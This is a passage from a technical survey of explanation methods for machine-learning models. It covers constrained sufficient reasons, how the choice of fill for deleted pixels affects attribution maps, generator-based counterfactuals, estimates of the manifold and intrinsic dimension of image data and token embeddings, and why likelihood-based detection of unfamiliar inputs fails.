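A set of features S is sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that no longer guarantees the output if any feature is dropped. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) introduced the name, and many later papers call the same thing an abductive explanation.

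*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the usual way to find a logical rule. The procedure starts with all the features and removes them one at a time. After each removal, a solver looks for an input that matches the original on the remaining features but gets a different class. If the solver finds one, the procedure puts the feature back. The rule guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence, so a rule for a loan approved with 99 percent confidence may also cover loans approved with 51 percent.

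Since F contains every combination of values, a single impossible input can force an extra feature into the rule. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives the example of a company that uses a classifier to select computer science graduates for interviews. The classifier accepts anyone who took knowledge representation and either logic or probability, and also accepts some students who took other courses. For a student who took only knowledge representation and logic, the sufficient reason contains both courses, because the classifier would reject someone who took knowledge representation alone.

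But the university doesn't allow that combination. Knowledge representation requires either logic or artificial intelligence, and artificial intelligence requires probability. Anyone who took knowledge representation must therefore also have taken logic or probability, so this one course guarantees an interview. The rule now needs one condition instead of two, although the classifier is the same.

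Gorji and Rubin replace F in the definition with the set C of inputs that satisfy the constraints. They proved that every ordinary sufficient reason contains a sufficient reason under the new definition that is at least as short. A solver can still use the whole input space if it counts impossible inputs as having the same answer as the case being explained. Counting them as having the opposite answer makes the rules as long as possible, because the rules must then exclude every impossible input.

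A shorter rule may also cover fewer cases. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on records of 6,945 patients with head injuries. For one patient, the ordinary reason had four conditions, including "not in age group 6" and "not in age group 7". Each patient belongs to exactly one age group, so "in age group 1" can replace both. The new rule has three conditions but no longer covers patients in groups 2 to 5. Gorji and Rubin return both rules because the choice depends on whether the user prefers a short rule or a general one.

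### Measured changes in length

People can write down the prerequisites for a course, but most datasets come without a list of constraints. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted if-then rules that had no exceptions in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the marital status is married". They then calculated the shortest sufficient reasons for three kinds of model, with and without these rules. The table gives the average number of features in each case for four datasets.

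| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

Contrastive explanations, which list features whose change would alter the prediction, became longer. For the neural network on census data, the average rose from 1.40 features to 2.15. In one example, a model predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". Changing his marital status to married would reverse the prediction, but under an extracted rule, men with this relationship are separated. The explanation has to include the relationship as well.

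Yu and colleagues also tested LIME's lines as if they were rules, by holding fixed the features that LIME credited with supporting the prediction. For the neural networks, these features guaranteed the prediction in 8 percent of cases over the whole input space, and in 48 percent once the extracted rules had excluded impossible inputs. In the additional 40 percent of cases, then, the features had failed only on impossible inputs. Low figures are expected in both tests, because a fitted line does not guarantee a prediction.

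### Reasons that come from the constraints

Constraints can also create sufficient reasons that have little to do with the model. Model A outputs x1. Suppose an alarm sounds when that output exceeds 2. Without constraints, the only sufficient reason at (3, 3) is x1 = 3. If the two readings must be equal, x2 = 3 is also a sufficient reason, even though the model ignores x2. Conditional Shapley values also give x2 credit because of this constraint.

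Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous and show that there can be an enormous number of them. Suppose a model uses only one of eleven yes-or-no features, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least five of the other ten are true. If all eleven are true, any five of those ten form a sufficient reason, so 252 of the 253 reasons leave out the only feature the model uses.

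Their solution is to compare coverage, the set of possible inputs to which a reason applies. They discard a reason if another sufficient reason covers all the same inputs and more. In the example with eleven features, this leaves only the feature that the model uses. Comparing coverage doesn't help with the thermometers, because x1 = 3 and x2 = 3 cover the same readings. Cooper and Amgoud would keep one of the two, but they can't tell from coverage which one the model uses.

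Comparing coverage also makes the calculation harder. Checking that a set of features is sufficient means searching for an input that breaks the guarantee. This problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Checking that no reason has better coverage means searching through the rival reasons and, for each one, searching for a counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud proved that this problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. Some models need no such search. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) proves that if a model consists of if-then rules that never conflict and have no redundant conditions, the rule that applies to a case is already a sufficient reason.

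### When the list of constraints is wrong

If a constraint is missing, a sufficient reason must also hold for some impossible inputs, so it may be longer than necessary, but its guarantee is still true. A false constraint can make the guarantee false. Gorji and Rubin give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. This constraint shortens the reason "drug A and not drug B" to "drug A". If a doctor does prescribe both, the shorter rule still applies to the patient, but the model may give a different answer. For a fitted line, by contrast, a neighbourhood that is either too wide or too narrow can distort the coefficients.

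Constraints extracted from data may be false. The rules that Yu and colleagues extracted were about 99 percent accurate on new records, but there were about 2,000 rules per dataset. If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1 percent of new records, the average new record breaks 20 of them, although the failures may be concentrated in a few unusual records. A record that breaks even one rule falls outside a guarantee that assumes them all. Yu and colleagues partly address this with an algorithm that finds a minimal set of rules on which a given explanation relies. The guarantee then holds for every input that satisfies those few rules, and a person can check whether they make sense.

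Another approach is to test the rule only on the records in a dataset, which amounts to assuming that no other inputs exist. Cooper and Amgoud show that this makes the calculation fast, even when the model's formula is unknown. But the resulting rules can contradict each other on a new case. A sample without unusual animals might lead someone to conclude that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two rules imply opposite answers.

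Constraints have not become a standard part of the definition. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) still requires a sufficient reason to hold for every combination of feature values. *FAME* (2026), which finds sufficient reasons for neural networks, narrows the inputs differently, requiring the rule to hold only within a small cube around the case. This combines the guarantee of a logical rule with a neighbourhood like LIME's. A cube excludes distant inputs but can still include unrealistic ones, since any cube around (3, 3) contains points where the two readings differ.

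## Editing images: deleted pixels, generated fill and counterfactuals

Fitted lines and logical rules depend on altered inputs that people usually don't look at. With photographs, anyone can see how strange the alterations are. A pixel has no empty value, so removing part of a photograph means replacing it with something else, such as a grey patch, a blur or an invented background. The model then reacts to the new content as well as to the loss of the old.

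This complicates the deletion test, a common way to check an attribution map. The test replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, usually with a fixed colour, and records the output after each step. If the model relies on those pixels, its output should fall quickly.

### Why a fall in the output is ambiguous

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a photograph that a classifier labels "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowers this to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background instead, with the car still in view, lowers it to 0.003. The background may matter that much to the classifier, or the grey shapes could have caused the fall by themselves, since its training photographs contained none like them.

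Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from about 77 percent to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects therefore remained, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

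### Retraining after removal

This finding led Hooker and colleagues to propose the remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR. For each attribution method, they compared the accuracy of the retrained networks with the accuracy of networks trained after random removal. On three collections of photographs, raw gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random removal. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better, one that averages the squared gradients and one that takes the variance of the gradients.

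The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. In the thermometer example, model A uses only x1. If someone deletes x1 and retrains, the new model can get the same temperature from x2, so accuracy doesn't fall and x1 appears not to matter. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone. But they argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model.

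Their artificial example shows how much the two models can differ. It has 16 features that share a source of noise, but only four also contain the signal that determines the label. They tested what they considered the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 features without signal first. Removing these features quickly reduced accuracy without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the other four.

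A linear model fitted to all 16 features uses 12 of them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. This original model relies on the 12, so the quick fall in the test without retraining is real, although Hooker and colleagues treat it as an error. The retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four remaining features.

ROAR also favours smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps improved its ROAR result on CIFAR-10, although smoothing adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR.

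### Models that expect missing features

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, which deals with text classifiers, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) hold that when a given model's output falls after its input is edited, the change in features is unambiguously the cause. A model for which the edited input was in-distribution would be a different model.

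Hase and colleagues are concerned with what determines the model's response to the edited input. Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation replaces each word with a mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in the training data for this task, so the network's output for it depends largely on the starting weights and training settings. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues call explanations that convey something else "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

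Their remedy is to add a copy of every text to the original training data. The copy has the same label but keeps only 5 to 50 percent of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. Unlike ROAR, the method explains the model that people will use.

The change also affected how good the explanations appeared. One measure is how much confidence the model loses when it is given only the words an explanation selects. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a random search found selections that made the standard model 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. The best selections from the same kind of search made the model trained with missing words 15.4 points less confident. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to score well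 on this measure, because some combinations of leftover words push the standard model's confidence to an extreme.

This remedy has to be part of the model's training, so it can't help explain an existing model. Hase and colleagues also don't claim that it removes every influence of the random seed.

### Five fills for radar images of floods

Unless the model is retrained, the result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Schlegel and Hänsch studied this in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), using about 450 hand-labelled satellite radar images from eleven floods. They trained one U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, to separate water from background. Water looks dark in these images because it reflects little of the radar signal back to the satellite.

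To explain a predicted flood, they altered one patch of the image at a time and measured the effect on the rest of the flood. The relevance of patch i is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{u\in A_i}\big[p_u(x)-p_u(\hat x_i)\big],$$

where A_i is the area the network had labelled as water, leaving out the patch itself, and p_u is the predicted probability of water at pixel u. A positive value means that the original patch supported the prediction, and a negative value means that it counted against it. Schlegel and Hänsch compared five fills:

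| Fill | Where the relevance appeared |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image | Positive almost everywhere, and higher on background than on water |
| Average background value | Varied with the scene, sometimes with opposite signs |
| One random value typical of the surroundings | Similar to the average background, but more scattered |
| Patch from another image | Similar to the average background, with more contrast between water and land |
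| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | Shorelines, narrow rivers and small patches of water |

The maps could contradict each other completely. For the same network and one group of images with large areas of water, using the average background value gave water positive relevance and land negative relevance, while shuffling the pixels reversed both signs. Schlegel and Hänsch compared the maps by plotting relevance against distance from the shoreline, and did not reduce the disagreement to a single score.

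The choice of fill value matters because it can add false evidence to an image. Water is dark, so filling a piece of dry land with the lowest value makes it look flooded, even though the edit is meant to remove evidence. Filling with the average background value changes dry land very little but makes water look like land.

A deletion test could in principle show which map is right, but it also needs a fill. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried random noise, which the network labelled as water wherever they put it. They then replaced water with the average background value and background with the average water value. With this fill, they measured how well the predicted flood still matched the true one as they deleted the highest-ranked regions. The score is the area under the curve of these measurements, and a low score means the prediction deteriorated quickly.

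Maps made with the lowest value typically had areas above 0.7, so the regions they ranked highest mattered little. Shuffling gave areas near 0.7 for two groups of images and near 0.3 for the other three. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that some of the low areas are coincidental, because shuffling breaks up small streams and so ranks them highly for the wrong reason.

No fill was best overall, but maps that ranked water above background did better whichever fill produced them. The test may partly explain this, since painting land over water is a direct way to spoil a prediction of water. The study shows how bad the disagreement can be, but it covers only one network and one kind of image, so that level of disagreement may not be typical.

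Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work by other researchers in which six attribution methods disagreed, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. In the flood study, the method stayed the same and only the fill changed. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist that would require authors to report such choices alongside their heat maps.

*DECAF* (You, 2026) tries to separate out the part of a model's response that depends on how the image is edited. The method takes two images that differ in one respect, such as the same object on two backgrounds, gradually reveals both from the same blank state, and compares the model's outputs at each stage. If the outputs for the complete images differ, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the outputs for the complete images are nearly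 equal, any earlier difference counts as fragility.

Changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80 percent. The evidence barely changed, while the fragility more than quadrupled. But a model that is uncertain about a case can also react strongly to partial images, so fragility need not come from unrealistic inputs.

### Fill from a generative model

Another option is to replace the missing pixels with something that could plausibly have been there. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use a generative model that completes an image from its visible part. If r is the hidden region, the probability of class c without it is the average over possible completions:

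$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim p_G(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c\mid x_r,x_{\setminus r})\big].$$

Filling in deleted pixels with an image generator applies the conditional rule for Shapley values to images, where the generator replaces the methods used for tables. Chang and colleagues search for the smallest region that preserves the classification when the generator fills in the rest of the image.

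They compared generated fill with the average colour, a blur and random colours. For one measure, they cropped the image to the highlighted region, enlarged it and ran the classifier again. The score is lower, which is better, when the region is small and the classifier still recognises it. Generated fill scored −0.02, and the three simpler fills scored between 0.73 and 0.84.

A second measure compares the highlighted region with a hand-drawn box around the object. Generated fill had an error rate of 57 percent on this measure, compared with 51 to 53 percent for the simpler fills and 47 percent for a fixed box in the centre of every image. Chang and colleagues did not expect a close match with the boxes, because a small region of context can be enough for the classifier. In one photograph of a fish, their map highlighted part of the net around the fish.

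Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well different fills remove an object. They covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and used a classifier to identify the species. It was right for 92.3 percent of the original photographs, 26.4 percent after blurring, 13.3 percent after greying out and 8.9 percent after generated fill. Random noise lowered accuracy further, to 4.4 percent, although the bird's outline was still visible. As with the deletion test, this drop is ambiguous because noise can disrupt a classifier as well as remove information.

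Whichever region a generator fills, the classifier's reaction to the generator's mistakes becomes part of the explanation. Chang and colleagues kept the smallest sufficient region and generated the rest, because searching for the smallest region to delete produced more artefacts. They suspected that this was because it is too easy to make a classifier favour one of the 999 other classes. Agarwal and Nguyen used the same generator and came to the opposite conclusion, because it filled the background with feathers and beaks when given only a bird. They therefore deleted the object and let the generator extend the background, which it was trained to do.

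Even a perfect generator could hide what a model uses. In the thermometer example, it would restore a missing x1 from x2, so model A's output wouldn't change and x1 would appear not to matter. Similarly, a generator given a bird's body can draw a new head, and the classifier may recognise the bird as easily as before. Generated fill measures only the importance of information that can't be predicted from the rest of the image, which can be much less than the model uses.

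### The smallest change that alters the output

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. A typical method searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x'),y^+\big)+\lambda\,d(x',x),$$

where y⁺ is the desired answer, the first term penalises any other answer, and d is the distance from the original.

Suppose both thermometers read 1.5 and an alarm sounds when the model's output reaches 2. The smallest change that brings the output to 2 moves the readings to (2, 1.5) for model A, (1.5, 2) for model B and (1.7, 1.4) for model C. These answers show how the models differ, but none is a possible pair of readings. If the two readings must stay equal, the answer is (2, 2) for all three models. For image classifiers, an unrestricted search over pixels tends to find adversarial examples.

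*xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) restricts the search to images that a generator G can produce. It finds a code z for the original image and adjusts the code until the classifier's prediction changes. This amounts to replacing x′ with G(z) in the formula above.

They used the method to look for gender bias in two hair-colour classifiers. One was trained on a broad set of faces, and the other only on black-haired men and blond women. A separate network checked whether the counterfactual had changed the person's apparent gender as well as their hair colour. It detected such a change for 17 percent of faces with the first classifier and 43 percent with the second. For blond women, the figures were 5 and 50 percent.

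Both classifiers used the same generator, so the difference between them is good evidence of bias in the second. The absolute figures are harder to interpret. With the first classifier, the apparent gender changed for 46 percent of black-haired men but for only 2 percent of black-haired women. Blond men are rare in this collection of photographs, and a generator trained on it may turn a man into a woman for that reason alone.

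Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, constrain the search to find the nearest code at which the original class and the chosen alternative are equally likely and every other class is less likely. Without these constraints, a search from one digit towards another often drifted into a third. They also add back any detail of the original image that the generator failed to reproduce.

CDeepEx explained a network that sorted faces into blond women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men with 95 percent accuracy. Its counterfactuals changed mainly the eyes, while the researchers' version of xGEMs changed most of the face and altered the eyes in the opposite direction. When the researchers lightened the eyes by hand in a photograph of a dark-haired woman, the network's output moved towards "blond", as CDeepEx had predicted. They concluded that the network had learned eye colour instead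 of hair colour. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the probability of "dark-haired woman" stayed above 0.9 throughout the edit, so eye colour influenced the output but was far from enough to change the answer.

Such explanations depend on both the classifier and the generator. Feghahati and colleagues trained a digit classifier on more and more examples of the digit 8 while leaving the generator unchanged, and the explanations of "why not 8?" improved along with the classifier. In an experiment with faces, they used a generator trained on a different collection, in which each face had an oval frame, and a faint oval appeared in the explanations. A search of this kind can also find only features that the generator can draw. If a classifier relies on a watermark and the generator never produces watermarks, no counterfactual will contain one.

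### When plausible counterfactuals are unfaithful

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) shows the conflict with a handwritten 9. Three methods each changed it into an image that the classifier confidently labelled 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, found by searching an autoencoder's codes, looked much more like a 7. All three are correct in that the classifier labels them 7, so this kind of correctness can't determine which one best represents what the classifier has learned.

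Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real data of the target class. They call it faithful if it could have come from the model's own distribution for that class. An ordinary classifier doesn't generate inputs, but one can obtain samples from it by treating its raw score for a class (the logit) as a measure of how typical an input is. Starting from a random input, one repeatedly applies

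$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon_j r_j,$$

where the energy E is minus the logit of the target class and r is random noise. Each step moves the input towards a higher score, with some noise so that the samples vary. Implausibility is then the counterfactual's average distance from real examples of the class, and unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples.

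Their own method, ECCCo, searches for an input that gets the desired answer, stays close to the original, has low energy and makes the model's prediction less uncertain. The table compares it with two other methods on Californian housing data; lower values are better. The ordinary networks learned only to classify, while the joint energy models also learned to give real data low energy.

| Method | Ordinary: unfaithful | Ordinary: implausible | Joint energy: unfaithful | Joint energy: implausible |
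|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Autoencoder search | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, plausibility and faithfulness conflict. The autoencoder search gives by far the most plausible counterfactuals, but they are hardly more faithful than the smallest change. ECCCo's are the most faithful and the least plausible. For the joint energy models, the conflict almost disappears, and the autoencoder search is as faithful as ECCCo. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual should look realistic only if the model has learned what realistic data look like. If it hasn't, a realistic counterfactual could give people unwarranted confidence in the model.

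The size of the conflict is less certain. On the ordinary networks, ECCCo's advantage in faithfulness over the autoencoder search is about 7 percent, and ECCCo directly minimises the energy that the measure depends on. On handwritten digits, all the methods score between 0.243 and 0.250 for unfaithfulness. The measure also requires gradients, so it doesn't apply to decision trees. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) presents a method for producing faithful counterfactuals for image classifiers.

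Another problem with the definition is that two networks that give identical probabilities for every input can have different "faithful" counterfactuals. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same function c(x) to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. But it changes the energy, and therefore the samples and the faithfulness scores. Joint energy training constrains c(x) because it requires real data to have low energy. Ordinary training doesn't constrain it, so the scores are least reliable for ordinary networks, where the conflict between plausibility and faithfulness appears.

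## Measuring whether images and word embeddings lie on a manifold

Projected gradients, restricted Shapley values and generated fill all depend on an estimate of where realistic inputs lie. Many papers proposing these methods assume that such inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. Researchers have tested this assumption on photographs and on the word vectors in language models. They have also tested whether models of the data can detect inputs that don't belong to it.

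### What the word "manifold" requires

A manifold has to look flat up close at every point, as the diagonal of equal thermometer readings does. If the second thermometer sometimes fails and reads 0, the readings lie on two lines, x1 = x2 and x2 = 0, which cross at (0, 0). No neighbourhood of the crossing looks like a single line, so the data no longer form a manifold, and a gradient there has no single tangent direction to be projected onto. If the faulty thermometer gave random readings instead, the data would fill an area as well as the diagonal. They still wouldn't form a manifold, because its dimension has to be the same everywhere. A smooth manifold also can't have corners or sharp points.

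No finite dataset can break these rules, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if its bends can be arbitrarily sharp. A test therefore has to limit the bending, usually by requiring a minimum reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has only one nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. Sharp bends, or two sheets that nearly touch, make the reach small.

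### Counting dimensions from the distances between neighbours

The number of dimensions of a data manifold is its intrinsic dimension. If points are spread evenly, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used an estimator based on this growth:

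$$\frac{1}{\hat d}=\frac{\ln(r_k/r_1)+\ln(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1},$$

where d̂ is the estimated dimension around an image and r_j is the distance from that image to its j-th nearest neighbour. Suppose k = 3 and the neighbours are at distances 1, 1.5 and 2. The two logarithms are 0.693 and 0.288, their average is 0.490, and the estimate is 2.0. With distances of 1.8, 1.9 and 2, the estimate is 12.8, because in many dimensions the nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. High estimates are also fragile: moving the second neighbour from 1.9 to 1.95 raises this one to 15.3. To get one figure for a dataset, Pope and colleagues averaged the right-hand side over many images before taking the reciprocal.

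| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

The estimator assumes that the data's density is constant within each neighbourhood, which nobody can check for real photographs. Pope and colleagues therefore tested it on images from a generator whose input they controlled. When they let only 10 of the generator's input numbers vary, the estimates settled near 10.

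The estimator is less accurate in higher dimensions. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 64,000 generated pictures of golden retrievers. The generator had 120 free inputs, but the estimated dimension was 22. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) found that this underestimation grows rapidly with the true dimension.

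They also proved that the estimates can't track the true dimension inside neural networks, even with a steady bias. Most network layers stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, so they cannot increase the dimension of their input, yet the estimates tend to rise over the first few layers. A crumpled sheet of paper illustrates how this can happen, because it is two-dimensional but seems to fill a volume at any scale coarser than its folds.

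The ImageNet figure of 43 may therefore be much too low. Even a true dimension of 1,000 would be less than 1 percent of the number of values in an image, so the claim that photographs occupy few dimensions is more likely to be right than any particular estimate.

### One manifold or several

If images of handwritten digits lay on a single manifold, the 1s would have the same number of dimensions as the 8s, although an 8 seems to have more ways to vary. Brown and colleagues proposed that images lie on a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions. The different dimensions would contradict the usual assumption of a single manifold, because a manifold can consist of several separate pieces only if they all have the same dimension.

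Brown and colleagues tested for gaps between the pieces by using a limitation of common image generators, which apply a continuous function to random noise. Because the noise fills one connected region, the generated images do too, so the generator cannot leave a gap between the 2s and the 8s. They compared one generator for a whole dataset with a separate generator for each class, using the same total computation. They scored the results with FID, which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. For digits, FID fell from 19.1 with one generator to 13.5 with one per class, but rose to 23.7 when they divided the images at random instead. For CIFAR-10, the three scores were 146.7, 133.3 and 154.7. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, dividing by class made the score worse, which they attribute to the small number of images in each class.

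The random division rules out the extra parameters of several generators as the cause of the improvement. A simpler explanation could still be that images in one class are more alike and so easier to generate, whether or not a gap separates them from the other images.

The evidence for different dimensions is more direct. In every dataset except SVHN, the estimates varied widely between classes, and much more than between random samples of the same class. Brown and colleagues also combined their retriever images, which had an estimated dimension of 22, with images the same generator produced using only one free input, which had an estimated dimension of 3. The estimate for the combined set was 5, which does not describe either group.

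If the classes are separate, any path from one to another must leave the data. This affects versions of Integrated Gradients that try to keep the path realistic, and any counterfactual that turns a 9 into a 7. Anders and colleagues estimated the tangent space separately for each class in CIFAR-10, which avoids mixing the classes but doesn't account for variation within a class. Brown and colleagues suspect that dimension also varies within a single connected piece of the data, which their hypothesis doesn't cover.

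### Handwritten digits with 24 directions, or 181

Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, used a generative model to examine the region around an image. Flow matching trains a network to gradually turn random noise into an image. They trained such a network on MNIST digits, shifted the starting noise in random directions, and recorded how the generated digits changed. Of the 784 possible directions of change, 24 accounted for 95 percent of the variance.

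When they shifted the half-finished images at t = 0.75 instead, the number rose to 181. Their theory, for an idealised version of the model, explains why. The part of a shift along the manifold survives, while the orthogonal part shrinks in proportion to 1 − t. By t = 0.99, where the experiment stopped, a shift made at the start keeps about 1 percent of its orthogonal part and one made at t = 0.75 keeps 4 percent, so later shifts leave more off-manifold change in the result. In another experiment on digits, about 100 directions stood out clearly from the rest.

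All of these numbers describe the trained generator as well as the digits, and they depend on when the shift occurs and on the 95 percent cut-off. Anders and colleagues assumed 30 dimensions for digits, and EMaP used two or three. This choice matters in practice because the theorem by Anders and colleagues limits the error of a manipulated gradient map to d/D, which is 0.02 with 13 dimensions and 0.23 with 181.

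### Word embeddings

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called a token embedding, in a table. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the token embeddings of four openly available models lie on a manifold.

For each token, they counted the other tokens within a distance r. On a d-dimensional manifold, this count grows roughly as r^d when r is smaller than the reach, so plotting its logarithm against log r gives a straight line with slope d. They rejected the hypothesis of a manifold around the token if the slope changed by more than chance would explain, at a significance level of 0.001.

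| Model | Tokens | Rejections | Median dimension, small r | Median dimension, larger r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The number of rejections is weak evidence against a manifold. If the 0.001 level applies to each token separately, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in the larger vocabularies and 32 in the smaller ones, close to the numbers in the table. The smallest p-values are much stronger evidence. They range from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ after allowing for the number of tests, and one genuine violation is enough to reject the claim that the embeddings lie on a manifold.

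Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis that lets the dimension fall at larger distances, as a rope looks three-dimensional up close but like a line from further away. Only a rise in slope violates this hypothesis, and they found 19 violations in GPT2, three in Mistral7B, one in Llemma7B and none in Pythia6.9B.

A rejection means the embeddings either don't form a manifold or form one that bends very sharply. Robinson and colleagues set the limit on r by looking at graphs for a sample of tokens, so the result depends partly on their judgement. They suggest that some irregularities come from words with several meanings, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. They also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but leave testing this for later.

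For explanations, another fact about embeddings may matter more. The model receives only the vectors in its table, so every point between two tokens is an input that no text can produce. Even a perfect tangent space at a token would contain directions without any real input a short distance away. (The activations in later layers vary with the context and are a separate case.)

### Why high density does not mean realistic

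An explainer could avoid geometry by training a generative model to estimate the probability density of the data and treating inputs with high density as realistic. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on house numbers from SVHN. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density of the house numbers roughly 2^3,300 times higher.

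The same thing happened with handwritten digits when the model was trained on pictures of clothing (1.833 against 2.958), and with two other kinds of generative model. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as particularly common when the new data are "simpler" than the training data.

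One explanation is that typical data lie away from the point of highest density. If 3,072 independent numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are 0, but the sample almost always lies about 55 units from that point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the model, not just whether it is high. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several cases where detection had failed before.

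Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, asked why a model never generates the images to which it gives such high densities. Their answer is that probability is density times volume, and the volume around simple images can be tiny. Consider a model in three dimensions that puts nearly all of its probability on a thin disc and a share δ on a distant needle. The disc has width σ in two directions and thickness ε in the third, while the needle has length σ and thickness ε in the other two. The ratio of their peak densities is

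$$\frac{p(\text{needle})}{p(\text{disc})}=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.00001σ, the needle is ten times as dense as the disc, but only one sample in 10,000 comes from it. This explains how a region can have high density and negligible probability, but not why the dense region should contain house numbers. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models like Glow mainly learn local relations between pixels, which many kinds of image share. Their detector accepts an input only if both its density and its local dimension under the model are high.

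### Detection in 2025 and 2026

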